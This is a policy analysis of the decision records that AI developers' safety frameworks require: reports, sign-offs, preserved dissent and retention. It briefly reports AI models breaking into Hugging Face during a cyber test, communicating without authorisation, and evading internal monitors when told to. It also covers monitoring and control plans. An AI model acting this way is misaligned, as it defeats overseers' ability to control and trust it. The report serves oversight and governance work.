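# Internal decision records under frontier AI safety frameworks and who may see them

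## What the records are and who produces them

A frontier AI safety framework sets out how a company that builds the most capable AI models will test them for catastrophic risks, what protections it will put in place and who decides whether to go ahead. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have also built on the idea.

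The frameworks are public, but most of the paperwork behind them is not. A decision to train, use or release a model produces test reports, comments, approvals and minutes. These are the decision records, the internal documents that show what the company decided, who decided it, on what evidence and why.

### The paper trail of one release

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra might have reached "Critical", the top level of cyber capability in its safety framework. A model can reach that level by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and building working attacks on them without human help. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company came to this view the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert assessments. The company paused internal work on Astra that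 did not yet meet stricter security controls.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated September 1, describes further testing in which the model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into attacks. Staff worried that Astra might have seen the material in training, so they built a second version from 20 more recent vulnerabilities. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI concluded that the model met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It launched the model two days later, with a seven-point summary titled *Safety overview* (2026) and a much longer system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model.

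There is little public information about how people weighed the evidence and approved the release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of leaders from across the company, recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that the SAG works from two reports, one of them a Safeguards Report on how staff designed the protections and checked that they work. The SAG then judges the remaining risk and advises leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

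The records on Astra should therefore include two reports, a recommendation, a decision by leadership and something sent to the committee. OpenAI did not mention the SAG or its advice in any of the three posts, or say whether any employee objected. The company may well have followed every step, but an outsider cannot tell from the posts. It is also not certain which procedure applied, because two weeks before the launch Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version of the framework was on its way.

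Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a fuller account of the company's process. In-house experts draft a Risk Report, which covers the risks of Anthropic's models and the reasons for going ahead. Colleagues then comment on the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) receive the report and the comments and make the decision. They send the decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), and the public gets a redacted version. An engineer's objection should therefore reach the directors and trustees, although the policy does not rule out passing on only a summary. Risk Reports appear every three to six months rather than with each model, so a model may be released between reports.

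### The 2023 origins

Both procedures date from late 2023. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's first policy defined capability levels and the protections each would require, and committed the company to pause if it could not provide them in time and to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI followed on December 18 with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, which covered paperwork in more detail. OpenAI (2023) assigned a dedicated Preparedness team to send the SAG, the leadership and the board a monthly report with the latest evidence on risk and any protective steps worth taking. A team that wanted to change the framework had to summarise the evidence for and against the change. The SAG's chair would forward each case to leadership with draft next steps and a rationale. Leadership would make the final decision and could decide without the SAG.

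It is not publicly known whether the monthly reports continued. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team, which wrote the reports. OpenAI denies disbanding the team.

### Five kinds of record

The documents in these sequences fall into five kinds.

- An *input report* puts the evidence before the people who will decide. Anthropic's full Risk Report is one, and so is OpenAI's Safeguards Report.
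- *Written feedback or dissent* is what colleagues, or trusted outsiders, wrote in response: a flaw in a test, a threat that the authors missed, a plain objection to release.
- A *recommendation and sign-off* record the advice and the answer to it. The sign-off is the approval of a named person or body, without which the step should not go ahead.
- *Minutes* are the formal record of a meeting of a board, committee or advisory group.
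- A *compliance file* holds the evidence on whether the company followed its own framework, including reports of suspected breaches and what an investigation found.

Minutes are the easiest of these records to overlook. In 2023 OpenAI promised to document "reports and decisions", which covers the start and end of a deliberation. The discussion in between, including who was unconvinced and why, is recorded only if somebody takes notes.

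The compliance file often draws on the other records. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy and listed where it had fallen short, in an entry still on the policy's web page (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company had already noted the weak tests in an internal input report, the Capability Report. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal but concluded that it needed a better way to track its compliance.

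Companies also write documents in response to legal duties. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules, and Anthropic has its own compliance framework.

The records can also concern training, not just releases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. That would require an input report, and presumably a sign-off, before there is a product to launch.

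### The people and bodies involved

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is the staff member responsible for carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy. The RSO approves development and deployment decisions, signs off each Risk Report together with the chief executive, and receives reports of suspected noncompliance. Staff can instead report to at least one executive outside the RSO's reporting line.

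The LTBT consists of trustees outside Anthropic's management who have powers over its board. It mostly reads records that others have written, and usually learns of a decision after the chief executive and the RSO have made it. Since April 2026 it can also ask for an outside review of a Risk Report.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews evidence and gives advice based on it. Under the 2023 rules, leadership appointed its members and chair, and the membership rotated every year. A company spokesperson later told Obsolete, for its article *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, that OpenAI had brought all its safety governance under the SAG and that one-year terms still applied.

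The SSC is now a committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board of directors. When OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee in 2024, Jay Peters of The Verge reported that management would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major releases and that the committee could delay a launch. The committee's own records are presumably minutes, briefing papers and any order to delay.

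The corporate board is ultimately responsible for the company. Anthropic's board approves changes to the safety policy and gets a quarterly update on reports of noncompliance. OpenAI has two boards, one for the Foundation and one for the public benefit corporation that runs the business. According to the critics' campaign Not For Private Gain (2026), agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware oblige the corporation's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission in safety and security decisions. The corporation's board minutes would be the obvious place to check whether they do.

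### Writing, keeping and reading

A duty to write requires somebody to create a record. A duty to keep forbids destroying the record during a retention period. A right to read allows a particular person to see it. A policy or law can contain any one of these without the others.

When someone reports a suspected breach of Anthropic's policy, the company must investigate promptly, document both the report and what it finds, and tell the board in the next quarterly update. But the policy sets no retention period for these records. Anthropic could delete them a year after telling the board without breaching the policy, and a director who then asked for the originals could not get them. Other company rules, or the law, may well forbid the deletion. Anthropic does promise to keep past versions of one public document online, its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists safety goals.

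A company can also have the information without getting it to anyone who would act on it. In 2026 OpenAI models running a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. US Representative Greg Casar afterwards wrote to Anthropic about its own test environments, asking whether anyone had collected network logs there and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. He was asking again because Anthropic's first reply had not addressed the point. Casar was right to separate the two questions, because a company can keep complete logs without making anyone responsible for reading them. He also noted OpenAI's admission that one of its teams had seen unauthorised communication by the models in late May, but that the significance of this was never communicated further up the company.

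Rights to read the records also differ in strength. An information right entitles its holder to receive certain documents or answers, while an inspection right lets the holder choose which underlying files to open. In its beta framework, OpenAI promised its board "appropriate documentation" without the board having to ask, which is an information right. The board could also require further reports and information from leadership, which is closer to inspection, but leadership would still write or select what the directors saw. The difference matters when an important document is left out, whether by oversight or on purpose.

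### Why the public report is not enough

The companies publish a great deal, some of it unflattering. OpenAI disclosed in its overview of Astra that the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says that Anthropic's August 2026 report is 186 pages long. He had been sceptical of these reports but now thinks they contain a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that the company had no obligation to release. His approval depends on Anthropic not "silently omitting the worst of it", which only somebody with access to the internal version can check.

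Some of the omissions are disclosed. The table of contents of Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February 2026, includes the entry "[Appendix redacted]". The company allows itself to redact material for legal reasons or to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy, and it commits to disclosing that each redaction exists.

Omissions of rejected options and internal disagreement are harder to spot than redactions because nothing in the text marks them. A Risk Report must explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks, but it need not list the alternatives that staff rejected. Anthropic's policy requires internal feedback to go to the board and the trustees, but does not commit the company to publishing it. Similarly, OpenAI wrote that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but did not say whether anyone had argued for a longer delay.

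Williams and Freund object that the new reports still rest largely on self-reporting, since Anthropic judges its own progress, decides what to redact, and must bring in an outside reviewer only under narrow conditions. After Williams and Freund wrote this, the trustees gained the power to request a review. That partly addresses the objection, but it does not help readers who have only the public version and cannot ask a trustee.

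Published documents also change after the decision. The log at the top of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists edits on three dates in the month of release. On September 22 the company replaced Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health-related evaluations, because the original runs used a faulty configuration. OpenAI was right to correct the card openly, and the scores probably had little effect on the decision to release. But anyone who wants to judge that decision needs the figures that leadership had in early September, and the corrected card no longer includes all of them.

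## What each framework requires to be written down

A company's safety framework contains the only public promise to write most of these records. Anthropic and OpenAI both promise to write a report on risk before their leaders decide, and to record some of the reasoning. They differ most in how they handle criticism. Anthropic must pass its staff's comments on a Risk Report to the board, while OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no clause preserving individual employees' objections. Neither framework states how long the company will keep any internal record.

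If a framework doesn't mention a record, that is weak evidence that the company doesn't keep it. Anthropic and OpenAI surely keep many files that their frameworks don't mention, because of laws, contracts or ordinary office habit. But unless a company has publicly promised to keep a file, its absence breaks no commitment that outsiders can hold the company to.

### Anthropic's Risk Report

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, specifies what a Risk Report must contain. Anthropic must explain how it chose which catastrophic threats to assess, and describe each one. For every model in scope, it must give the test results, any other evidence it weighed and the protections in place, and discuss how well those protections work. It must then estimate the remaining risk, for each threat and overall, and explain whether it believes the benefits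 justify that risk.

The question about benefits is fairly new. Until February 2026, Anthropic used two separate documents, which it had introduced in version 2.0 of the policy and kept through version 2.2. In the Capability Report, staff gathered evidence for the required affirmative case that a model was far enough below each dangerous level of capability. The Safeguards Report covered the protections. Anthropic had also committed to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, so it did not have to document anything further once it had shown that the protections were strong enough.

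Version 3.0 dropped that unconditional commitment. Anthropic can now go ahead with a model it considers significantly risky in absolute terms if it believes the benefits are worth it. The policy rightly requires this reasoning to be written down, since the decision depends heavily on it.

Experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it before it goes to the chief executive and the RSO, and then to the board and the LTBT. The drafters may revise the report in response to their colleagues' comments, so a director may read a comment about a flaw that no longer appears in the report. To judge whether the drafters fixed the problem or only reworded the passage, the director would need the earlier draft, which Anthropic does not promise to keep. The drafters also do not have to answer the comments they reject.

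Criticism from outside the company is less certain to reach the board. Anthropic says it will "usually" ask trusted outside experts for their views as well, and any comments go to the chief executive and the RSO. Those two must then send the board and the trustees the decision, the report and the internal feedback, but they are not required to send the outside comments. This may just be loose drafting, but as written, the board might never see an outside expert's warning against a release.

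The chief executive and the RSO must share their decision, but they do not have to add their own reasons. The report will usually supply the reasons. If the two approve a report over a serious objection, however, a later reader will find the objection and the approval but may have to guess why they approved it. The policy also has no rule for what happens if the two disagree.

Anthropic adds a stricter procedure for marginal risk analysis, the argument that a company's models add relatively little danger given the systems other companies already run. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. The report must also compare Anthropic's models and protections with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected the assessment, set out the benefits of continuing, and list what Anthropic did to warn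 the public and press for regulation.

This is the best-documented decision in the policy, and it should be, because "others are doing it too" is an easy argument to abuse. The weak point is the trigger, because the policy does not assign anyone to decide whether marginal risk played a "major role". Executives who want to go ahead could therefore call it minor, though the directors and trustees would still receive the report afterwards and could object to that description.

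### Decisions between Anthropic's reports

Models come out more often than Risk Reports. If Anthropic's staff start using a powerful new model for autonomous research a week after one report, the next might be nearly six months away.

Under the policy, the next Risk Report must discuss how Anthropic decided to use the model internally and whether that decision still looks reasonable given anything noteworthy that has emerged since. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose risks well beyond those it has already analysed in public. This requirement covers risks from automated research and from high-stakes misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend in a setting where it could do serious damage.

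Written reviews of past decisions are useful, but they work much better if someone recorded the reasoning at the time, which the policy does not require. Without that record, whoever writes the next report would be reconstructing a decision from memory, knowing how it turned out. The 30-day analysis helps, but the 30 days start when the company makes its determination about the risk, which may be after staff began using the model.

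A similar rule applies to public releases. If Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model without waiting for the next Risk Report. The policy's four feedback steps apply only to Risk Reports, and analyses published between them have no feedback procedure of their own. The RSO must still approve the deployment decision, but an engineer who thinks the analysis of a new model is wrong has no guarantee that their comment will reach the directors with the analysis, as it would with a Risk Report.

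The policy covers an internal model if its risks significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report, or if the company uses it for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Nobody has to write down why staff started using any other internal model, so less risky models may not appear in the company's records under the policy at all. Saving effort here seems reasonable as long as someone records how the company judged that the model was out of scope, but the policy does not require this.

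### Breaches, interpretations and logs at Anthropic

Anthropic is more specific about complaints, which it must document along with its findings. Staff can make them anonymously. If a complaint concerns the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The quarterly updates to the board cover every report, including those the company could not substantiate. Otherwise, a manager could dismiss a complaint as unfounded without the directors ever learning of it. When an investigation confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly, without waiting for the quarterly update.

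The policy does not specify what a quarterly update must contain, so a table with the number of complaints and their outcomes would probably satisfy it. Anthropic also promises "appropriate and proportional" corrective action, but it must document only the report and the findings, not the action it takes. A director could therefore learn that a team had skipped a test without learning what the company did about it.

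The RSO also makes judgment calls on what the policy means and how it applies, and reviews major contracts for consistency with it, but has no duty to write anything down for either task.

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for AI systems that dramatically accelerate AI research. The question had come up in discussion whether a model would cross the threshold if overall progress were steady or slowing but still dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools. Anthropic decided that it would not, and explained the change in the policy's public changelog. If the RSO had instead settled the question by interpreting the existing threshold, the effect on a model could have been the same, but no clause would have required a record.

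The policy's strongest language about keeping records concerns logs, which record what people and machines did but not why anyone approved it. Anthropic plans to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state by the time AI can automate its research. It would collect and maintain logs of all critical AI development work in one place, and AI systems would search them for security threats, misconduct by people or models, and training that conflicts with the company's published principles for Claude. The policy sets no retention period for these logs. The plan appears in a summary of plans, many of them from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic describes as public targets and not hard commitments.

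### OpenAI's two reports

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, adopted separate reports on capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic was using the same two reports at the time, and OpenAI acknowledged the similarity in a footnote. OpenAI still uses this format, which Anthropic has since dropped.

The Capabilities Report contains the results of the automated tests that OpenAI runs on every covered model before deployment, and any observations that affect how to interpret them. The Safeguards Report must list the ways severe harm could occur and match each to specific protections. It also covers how well those protections work, how much risk remains and any notable limits of the information. Requiring those limits is a good idea because it makes the writers record their own doubts.

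Version 2 of OpenAI's framework does not specify who must write either report or require a signature, so after a reorganisation it could be hard to find out who was responsible for a given number. The 2023 beta framework assigned the monthly risk report to a dedicated Preparedness team.

Both reports go to the SAG. On capabilities, the group can conclude that a model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper research. On safeguards, it can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the protections insufficient and propose others. OpenAI promises to document the relevant reports and "SAG's decision and reasoning". This is the framework's clearest duty to record reasons, and it covers decisions both for and against release.

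The clause does not protect dissenting members. OpenAI's leadership still appoints the SAG's members and its chair, and the chair makes any final decision the group needs. If most members opposed a release and the chair supported it, the chair's view would become the SAG's decision. The company could then document that decision and the reasoning behind it accurately while omitting the majority's objections. A short rule allowing members to attach a separate opinion would fix this with almost no extra work.

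The framework applies if a deployment has a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous threshold and no existing Safeguards Report covers the risk, so not every release needs new records. Small updates usually fall outside it, as do compressed versions of a model that OpenAI has already found to be below the threshold. The SAG decides unclear cases. A missing report may therefore be proper, and in an unclear case the record to ask for is the SAG's ruling that the framework did not apply.

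Version 2 is least complete for the most dangerous models. OpenAI committed to halt development of any model at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards and security controls to a Critical standard. In April 2025 it had no such models and expected to update the framework before it had one. It has since released Astra, which it judged to be at that level. A dated, written Critical standard should therefore exist, with a record of who approved it. Version 2 does not name such a document or make anyone responsible for signing it.

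OpenAI is also less specific than Anthropic about breaches. Employees can raise concerns about violations, and the company will "track and appropriately investigate" them and correct any violations it confirms. Tracking implies some kind of list, but the framework doesn't require OpenAI to document its findings or report regularly to the board on complaints.

### When OpenAI's leadership rejects the advice

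OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The SAG must give leadership a rationale with its recommendations, but the framework does not require leadership to explain its decision to the SAG.

If OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) advises against a release and the chief executive goes ahead, OpenAI must document the SAG's reasoning, but the file may contain no argument for the release. The framework also lets the chief executive decide without the SAG, so that the group cannot "filibuster", and in that case there may be no SAG reasoning to document. If the SAG clears a model and the chief executive holds it back, the file may contain only the case for release, so a successor could not learn from it what worried the chief executive.

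OpenAI partly fills the gap by promising to publish its reasoning for major deployment decisions, along with any other decisive context. On a generous reading, this would include the reason for overruling the SAG. However, OpenAI may summarise or redact these disclosures, for example to protect its intellectual property, and the three posts on Astra did not mention the SAG. A company is also unlikely to volunteer in a launch announcement that its safety group advised against the launch.

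The board's Safety and Security Committee can require reports from leadership, so it could ask for the reasons, but only if it knew that leadership and the SAG had disagreed.

The clause requiring executives to explain every departure from the SAG's advice is worth including, because a paragraph from the chief executive takes little effort and lets the record show both sides of the decision. It may lead executives to follow advice they think is wrong, or to press the SAG to soften its recommendation so that no departure appears. The second risk already exists without the clause, since leadership appoints the group.

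### OpenAI's justification for accepting risk

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 in response to Californian and European rules, adds a second set of duties. OpenAI said at the time that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so both apply.

Under the newer text, OpenAI must document why a model's risks are acceptable, including reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". If the company accepted a model's hacking ability because its monitors caught nearly every attack in testing, the file should state that a serious failure of the monitors would invalidate the justification. Someone reading the file a year later can then check whether such a failure has happened, without having to work out what the decision relied on. This is probably the most useful clause in these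 frameworks for a successor.

The justification also covers more risks than the Preparedness Framework, which concerns harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The governance framework covers foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as covert influence campaigns, which OpenAI had moved out of the Preparedness Framework in 2025. OpenAI acknowledges that its methods for assessing manipulation are at an early stage, so that part of the file may contain little detail.

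This only partly closes the gap over leadership's reasons. When leadership releases a model against the SAG's advice, somebody has to write down why the risk is acceptable. But the company draws on recommendations from the SAG and outside experts "as available and appropriate", and the author does not have to mention that the SAG advised otherwise or answer its argument. Nobody has to justify a decision to hold a model back. The framework also does not say who must write or sign the document. It makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for compliance in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible in the European Union, and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more on who decides.

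OpenAI must also record the results of its risk assessments in a Model Report. If it has reasonable grounds to think that the basis for accepting a model's risks has been materially undermined, it must reassess those risks and update the report as appropriate, at least for models under the EU AI Act. Further training that changes a model's abilities could undermine that basis, as could a serious incident. For its most capable models, OpenAI will decide every six months whether an update is due. It can skip the update if the model's abilities have not materially changed or if a more capable model will follow within a month. The second exception is practical, but it could leave an older model's report out of date while many people still use the model.

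Two smaller duties help document how OpenAI's governance framework changes. OpenAI must publish any material change and its justification within 30 days. It must also assess the framework at least once a year, and draft a plan to correct the problem if it finds that it has not followed the EU Code of Practice. A written retrospective after a safety incident is optional.

### OpenAI's new rules for training

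On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to unify its safeguards across training and deployment. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company explained that it had temporarily slowed its work after the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence on Astra. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned run was still on hold.

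The post also said that when the monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Calling something a false alarm is a new kind of safety decision, even if a small one, and a large company might make many of them in a week. OpenAI did not mention keeping a record of who made each decision or why.

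On September 28, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before frontier training continues. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that an activity is safe enough. Engineers already use safety cases in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called them an aspiration for AI because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. It described its guidelines as initial and expected them to change.

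The guidelines would create several new records. According to 卜's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the team behind a training run first completes its safety case. Someone else then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and independently assessing the risk. The training team must respond. The file then goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.

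The dissent report is an improvement on both companies' existing rules. Anthropic invites criticism and passes it on, but nobody has to reply to it. OpenAI's framework preserves the SAG's reasoning, which may be critical, but not the objections of individual employees. With a dissent report, somebody has the job of objecting, so the objection does not depend on an employee's willingness to annoy colleagues, and the reply is filed with the objection.

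Assigned dissent has a known weakness in that the author may not believe what they write. An engineer who truly opposes a run may not get the assignment, and 卜 does not describe a way for that engineer to add to the file. A team could also choose a gentle critic. The best arrangement would be to assign one critic, invite objections from everyone else, and reply to both.

Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive makes all final decisions. It is unclear whether the chief executive could overrule a veto by the chief scientist and, if so, whether either would have to explain their decision in writing. 卜 reports no duty to give reasons for using a veto or for declining to use one.

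The guidelines make the senior leader in charge of a training run directly responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, which is the closest any OpenAI text comes to naming an owner for a document. OpenAI also plans to count safety in performance reviews. If someone discovers a problem that might invalidate a safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company should start a prepared plan to pause every affected run. This puts into practice the governance framework's idea that a justification should state when it would fail.

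OpenAI wants to store transcripts of its AI agents' actions in a form nobody can alter, for all reinforcement learning, evaluations and internal use. The 2025 framework listed an uneditable log of agent actions only as one example of a safeguard the company might choose. An investigator could use the transcripts to check a safety case's claims against what the model did. 卜's account of the proposal gives no retention period, so the transcripts may still be deleted eventually.

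After a serious case of misaligned behaviour, OpenAI researchers would have to investigate the root cause through experiments on the training process and post regular updates inside the company. After the investigation, OpenAI would publish the conclusions, a post-mortem and the changes it had made. If the company follows this, it will replace the optional retrospective with a required written account, at least for the worst incidents.

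卜 presents the guidelines as requirements and reports that OpenAI is already putting them into practice internally. OpenAI's own wording is softer. It described what it thinks "should be" part of a safety case and was still working on a framework to codify the practices. Until OpenAI publishes that framework, a team that skipped the dissent report would be departing from a guideline but not clearly breaking a rule.

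The rewrite announced in August does not seem to have produced a new Preparedness Framework yet. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists nine posts between October 7 and November 9, 2026, including a revised specification for model behavior but no new framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated November 18, describes layers of protection for research, internal use and public release, including sandboxes and monitoring. OpenAI is apparently changing its practice step by step while version 2, from April 2025, remains the published framework. Anyone examining a decision from late 2026 should therefore ask which internal procedure applied on the day, because the public framework may not describe it.

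### Google DeepMind and other developers

Google DeepMind's framework has governance bodies review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold, a level of capability that calls for a response. The clause, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison on the forum LessWrong, gives three examples of these bodies: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council.

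Under Google DeepMind's framework, there should be a written plan and an approval by at least one council. The framework does not specify which one, because it lists the councils as examples joined by "and/or", so someone looking for the sign-off on a particular model might have to ask all three. Minutes matter more here than at Anthropic, where two named officers decide, because a council's approval alone does not show who argued against it. This wording dates from 2025, and Google DeepMind may have changed it since.

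Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon have their own frameworks, and the rules at Anthropic and OpenAI are no guide to what those contain.

### The clauses side by side

In the table, "silent" means the published text has no clause on the point, whatever the company does in practice. "Not assessed" means the table contains no finding either way. The row on training safety cases describes guidelines, while the other OpenAI rows describe published frameworks.

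| Developer | Document | Signatory | Reasons required | Dissent preserved | Retention period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk Report | Chief executive and RSO; also the board and LTBT if marginal risk plays a major role | Yes, including whether benefits justify the risks | Internal feedback goes to the board and LTBT; no duty to reply | Silent |
| Anthropic | Analysis published between Risk Reports | Silent; the RSO approves deployment decisions | Yes, on the model's risks | Silent | Silent |
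| Anthropic | Noncompliance report and findings | Silent | Findings only | Updates to the board include unsubstantiated reports | Silent |
| OpenAI | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report | Silent | Yes, including remaining risk and limits of the evidence | Silent | Silent |
| OpenAI | SAG decision | SAG; the chair has the final say | Yes | Silent | Silent |
| OpenAI | Leadership decision | Chief executive or a designated person | Published reasoning for major deployments; silent on departures from SAG advice | Silent | Silent |
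| OpenAI | Justification for accepting risk | Silent | Yes, with conditions under which it may fail | Silent | Silent |
| OpenAI | Safety case for training (guidelines) | Senior leaders, each with a veto | Yes | Dissent report, with a reply from the training team | None reported |
| Google DeepMind (2025 text) | Response plan | One or more governance councils | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |
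| Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |

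## Writing records that still make sense after their authors leave

A company can meet every documentation requirement in its framework and still leave a file that nobody can use two years later. The people who wrote it knew which test was unreliable, who had objected and what "acceptable" meant at the time, so they saw no need to write those things down. Staff at AI companies change quickly, and the people who take over will not know any of this.

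### Turnover among the people who decide

Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve one-year terms, and the company expects the chair to rotate. Anyone who was a member when OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 will need two reappointments to still be in the group in late 2028, when people may well still be using the model.

OpenAI rotates the group's members to bring in fresh perspectives, and newcomers are more likely to question an old decision. The framework also lets leadership reappoint members so that the group keeps some of its knowledge and experience. But continuity then depends on particular people staying. If the two members who understood a difficult decision leave in the same year, reappointing their colleagues does not help much.

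Anthropic has changed its Responsible Scaling Officer at least once. *Anthropic Updates Its Responsible Scaling Policy With New Danger Thresholds*, a news summary of the October 2024 revision, mentions a new person in charge of enforcement. Jared Kaplan took over the role from Sam McCandlish; both are co-founders. McCandlish stayed at the company, so Kaplan could ask him what an old entry meant. A future officer may not be able to ask their predecessor, who may never have written down some rulings on what the policy means.

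The most disputed case is OpenAI's Preparedness team, which the company denies disbanding. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had already stepped down as its head in 2025. Constantin (2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*) relayed the Financial Times's report that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, divided by subject. OpenAI replied that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

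Whether or not "disbanded" is the right word, both accounts put different people in charge of different subjects, and some records belong to more than one subject. OpenAI's framework warns that a model good enough at hacking could bypass the company's sandboxes and monitors, which would weaken the company's ability to track every other risk. A report on a model's hacking ability is therefore also evidence about biological risk. If only the cybersecurity lead keeps the report, the biology lead may rely on a monitor without knowing that a colleague has doubts about it.

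There seems to be no public information about how anyone handed over files in any of these cases. The published frameworks have no handover procedure, and neither company has described an outgoing chair or officer briefing a successor. The files probably survived, since large companies keep most documents on shared systems, so successors are more likely to be missing the explanations than the files.

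### Evidence from other workplaces

American nuclear plants had this problem on a large scale. US regulations define a plant's design basis as the functions each part must perform and the values engineers chose as limits for its design. In the mid to late 1980s, inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found that some owners had not properly maintained this information and were modifying their plants without understanding it.

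Many owners then started programmes to reconstruct what they had lost. The NRC examined these programmes in *An Assessment of Design Control Practices and Design Reconstitution Programs in the Nuclear Power Industry* (1991). In a 1992 policy statement, it stressed the importance of current and accessible design documents but left the reconstruction largely voluntary. This was not enough, and in October 1996, after serious problems at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, the NRC required plant owners to explain in writing, under oath, why they were confident that their plants matched their design bases.

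Because these are inspection findings, they show that the problem was widespread enough to worry a regulator, but they do not give a reliable rate. The comparison with AI is still useful because the owners could inspect every pipe in the plant. They no longer knew why a pipe had to be that thick, and so whether they could safely replace it with a thinner one.

Reconstruction would probably be harder at an AI company. A nuclear engineer can measure the pipe and redo the calculation, because the physics has not changed. To redo a 2024 judgment about a model's abilities, staff would need the same model, test software and methods for drawing out its abilities. OpenAI treats any single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, partly because those methods keep improving. If staff rerun a test two years later and get a higher score, they won't know what the original group should have concluded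 from its evidence. But many decisions about AI models stop mattering within a few years, while nuclear plants run for decades.

Research on staff turnover gives some support for writing things down. *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance* (Ton and Huckman, 2008) studied 48 months of data from the US stores of a large retail chain. On average, higher turnover was associated with lower profit margins and worse customer service. But in stores where managers followed the standard procedures closely, higher turnover did no measurable harm.

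Well-run stores may have differed in other ways. Much of a store's work also repeats from week to week, so the result applies better to routine safety work, such as running a standard set of tests, than to a safety group's judgment about a model unlike any before it.

Organisations can also lose knowledge while their staff stay. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, studied American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. They found that what the yards had learned from experience faded quickly, and that turnover did not explain the loss. Thompson (2007) used better data in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* and found much slower forgetting. Because the two estimates differ so much, it would be unwise to apply a rate of forgetting from either study to an AI company.

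The studies closest to this problem concern design rationale, the recorded reasons behind an engineering design. *A survey of architecture design rationale* (Tang et al., 2006) collected 81 responses from people who design software systems. Most thought documenting reasons was important, and they said they often used reasons when choosing between designs, but they also reported barriers to writing them down. Surveys like this are weak evidence about use, because people tend to overstate how often they do what they consider good practice.

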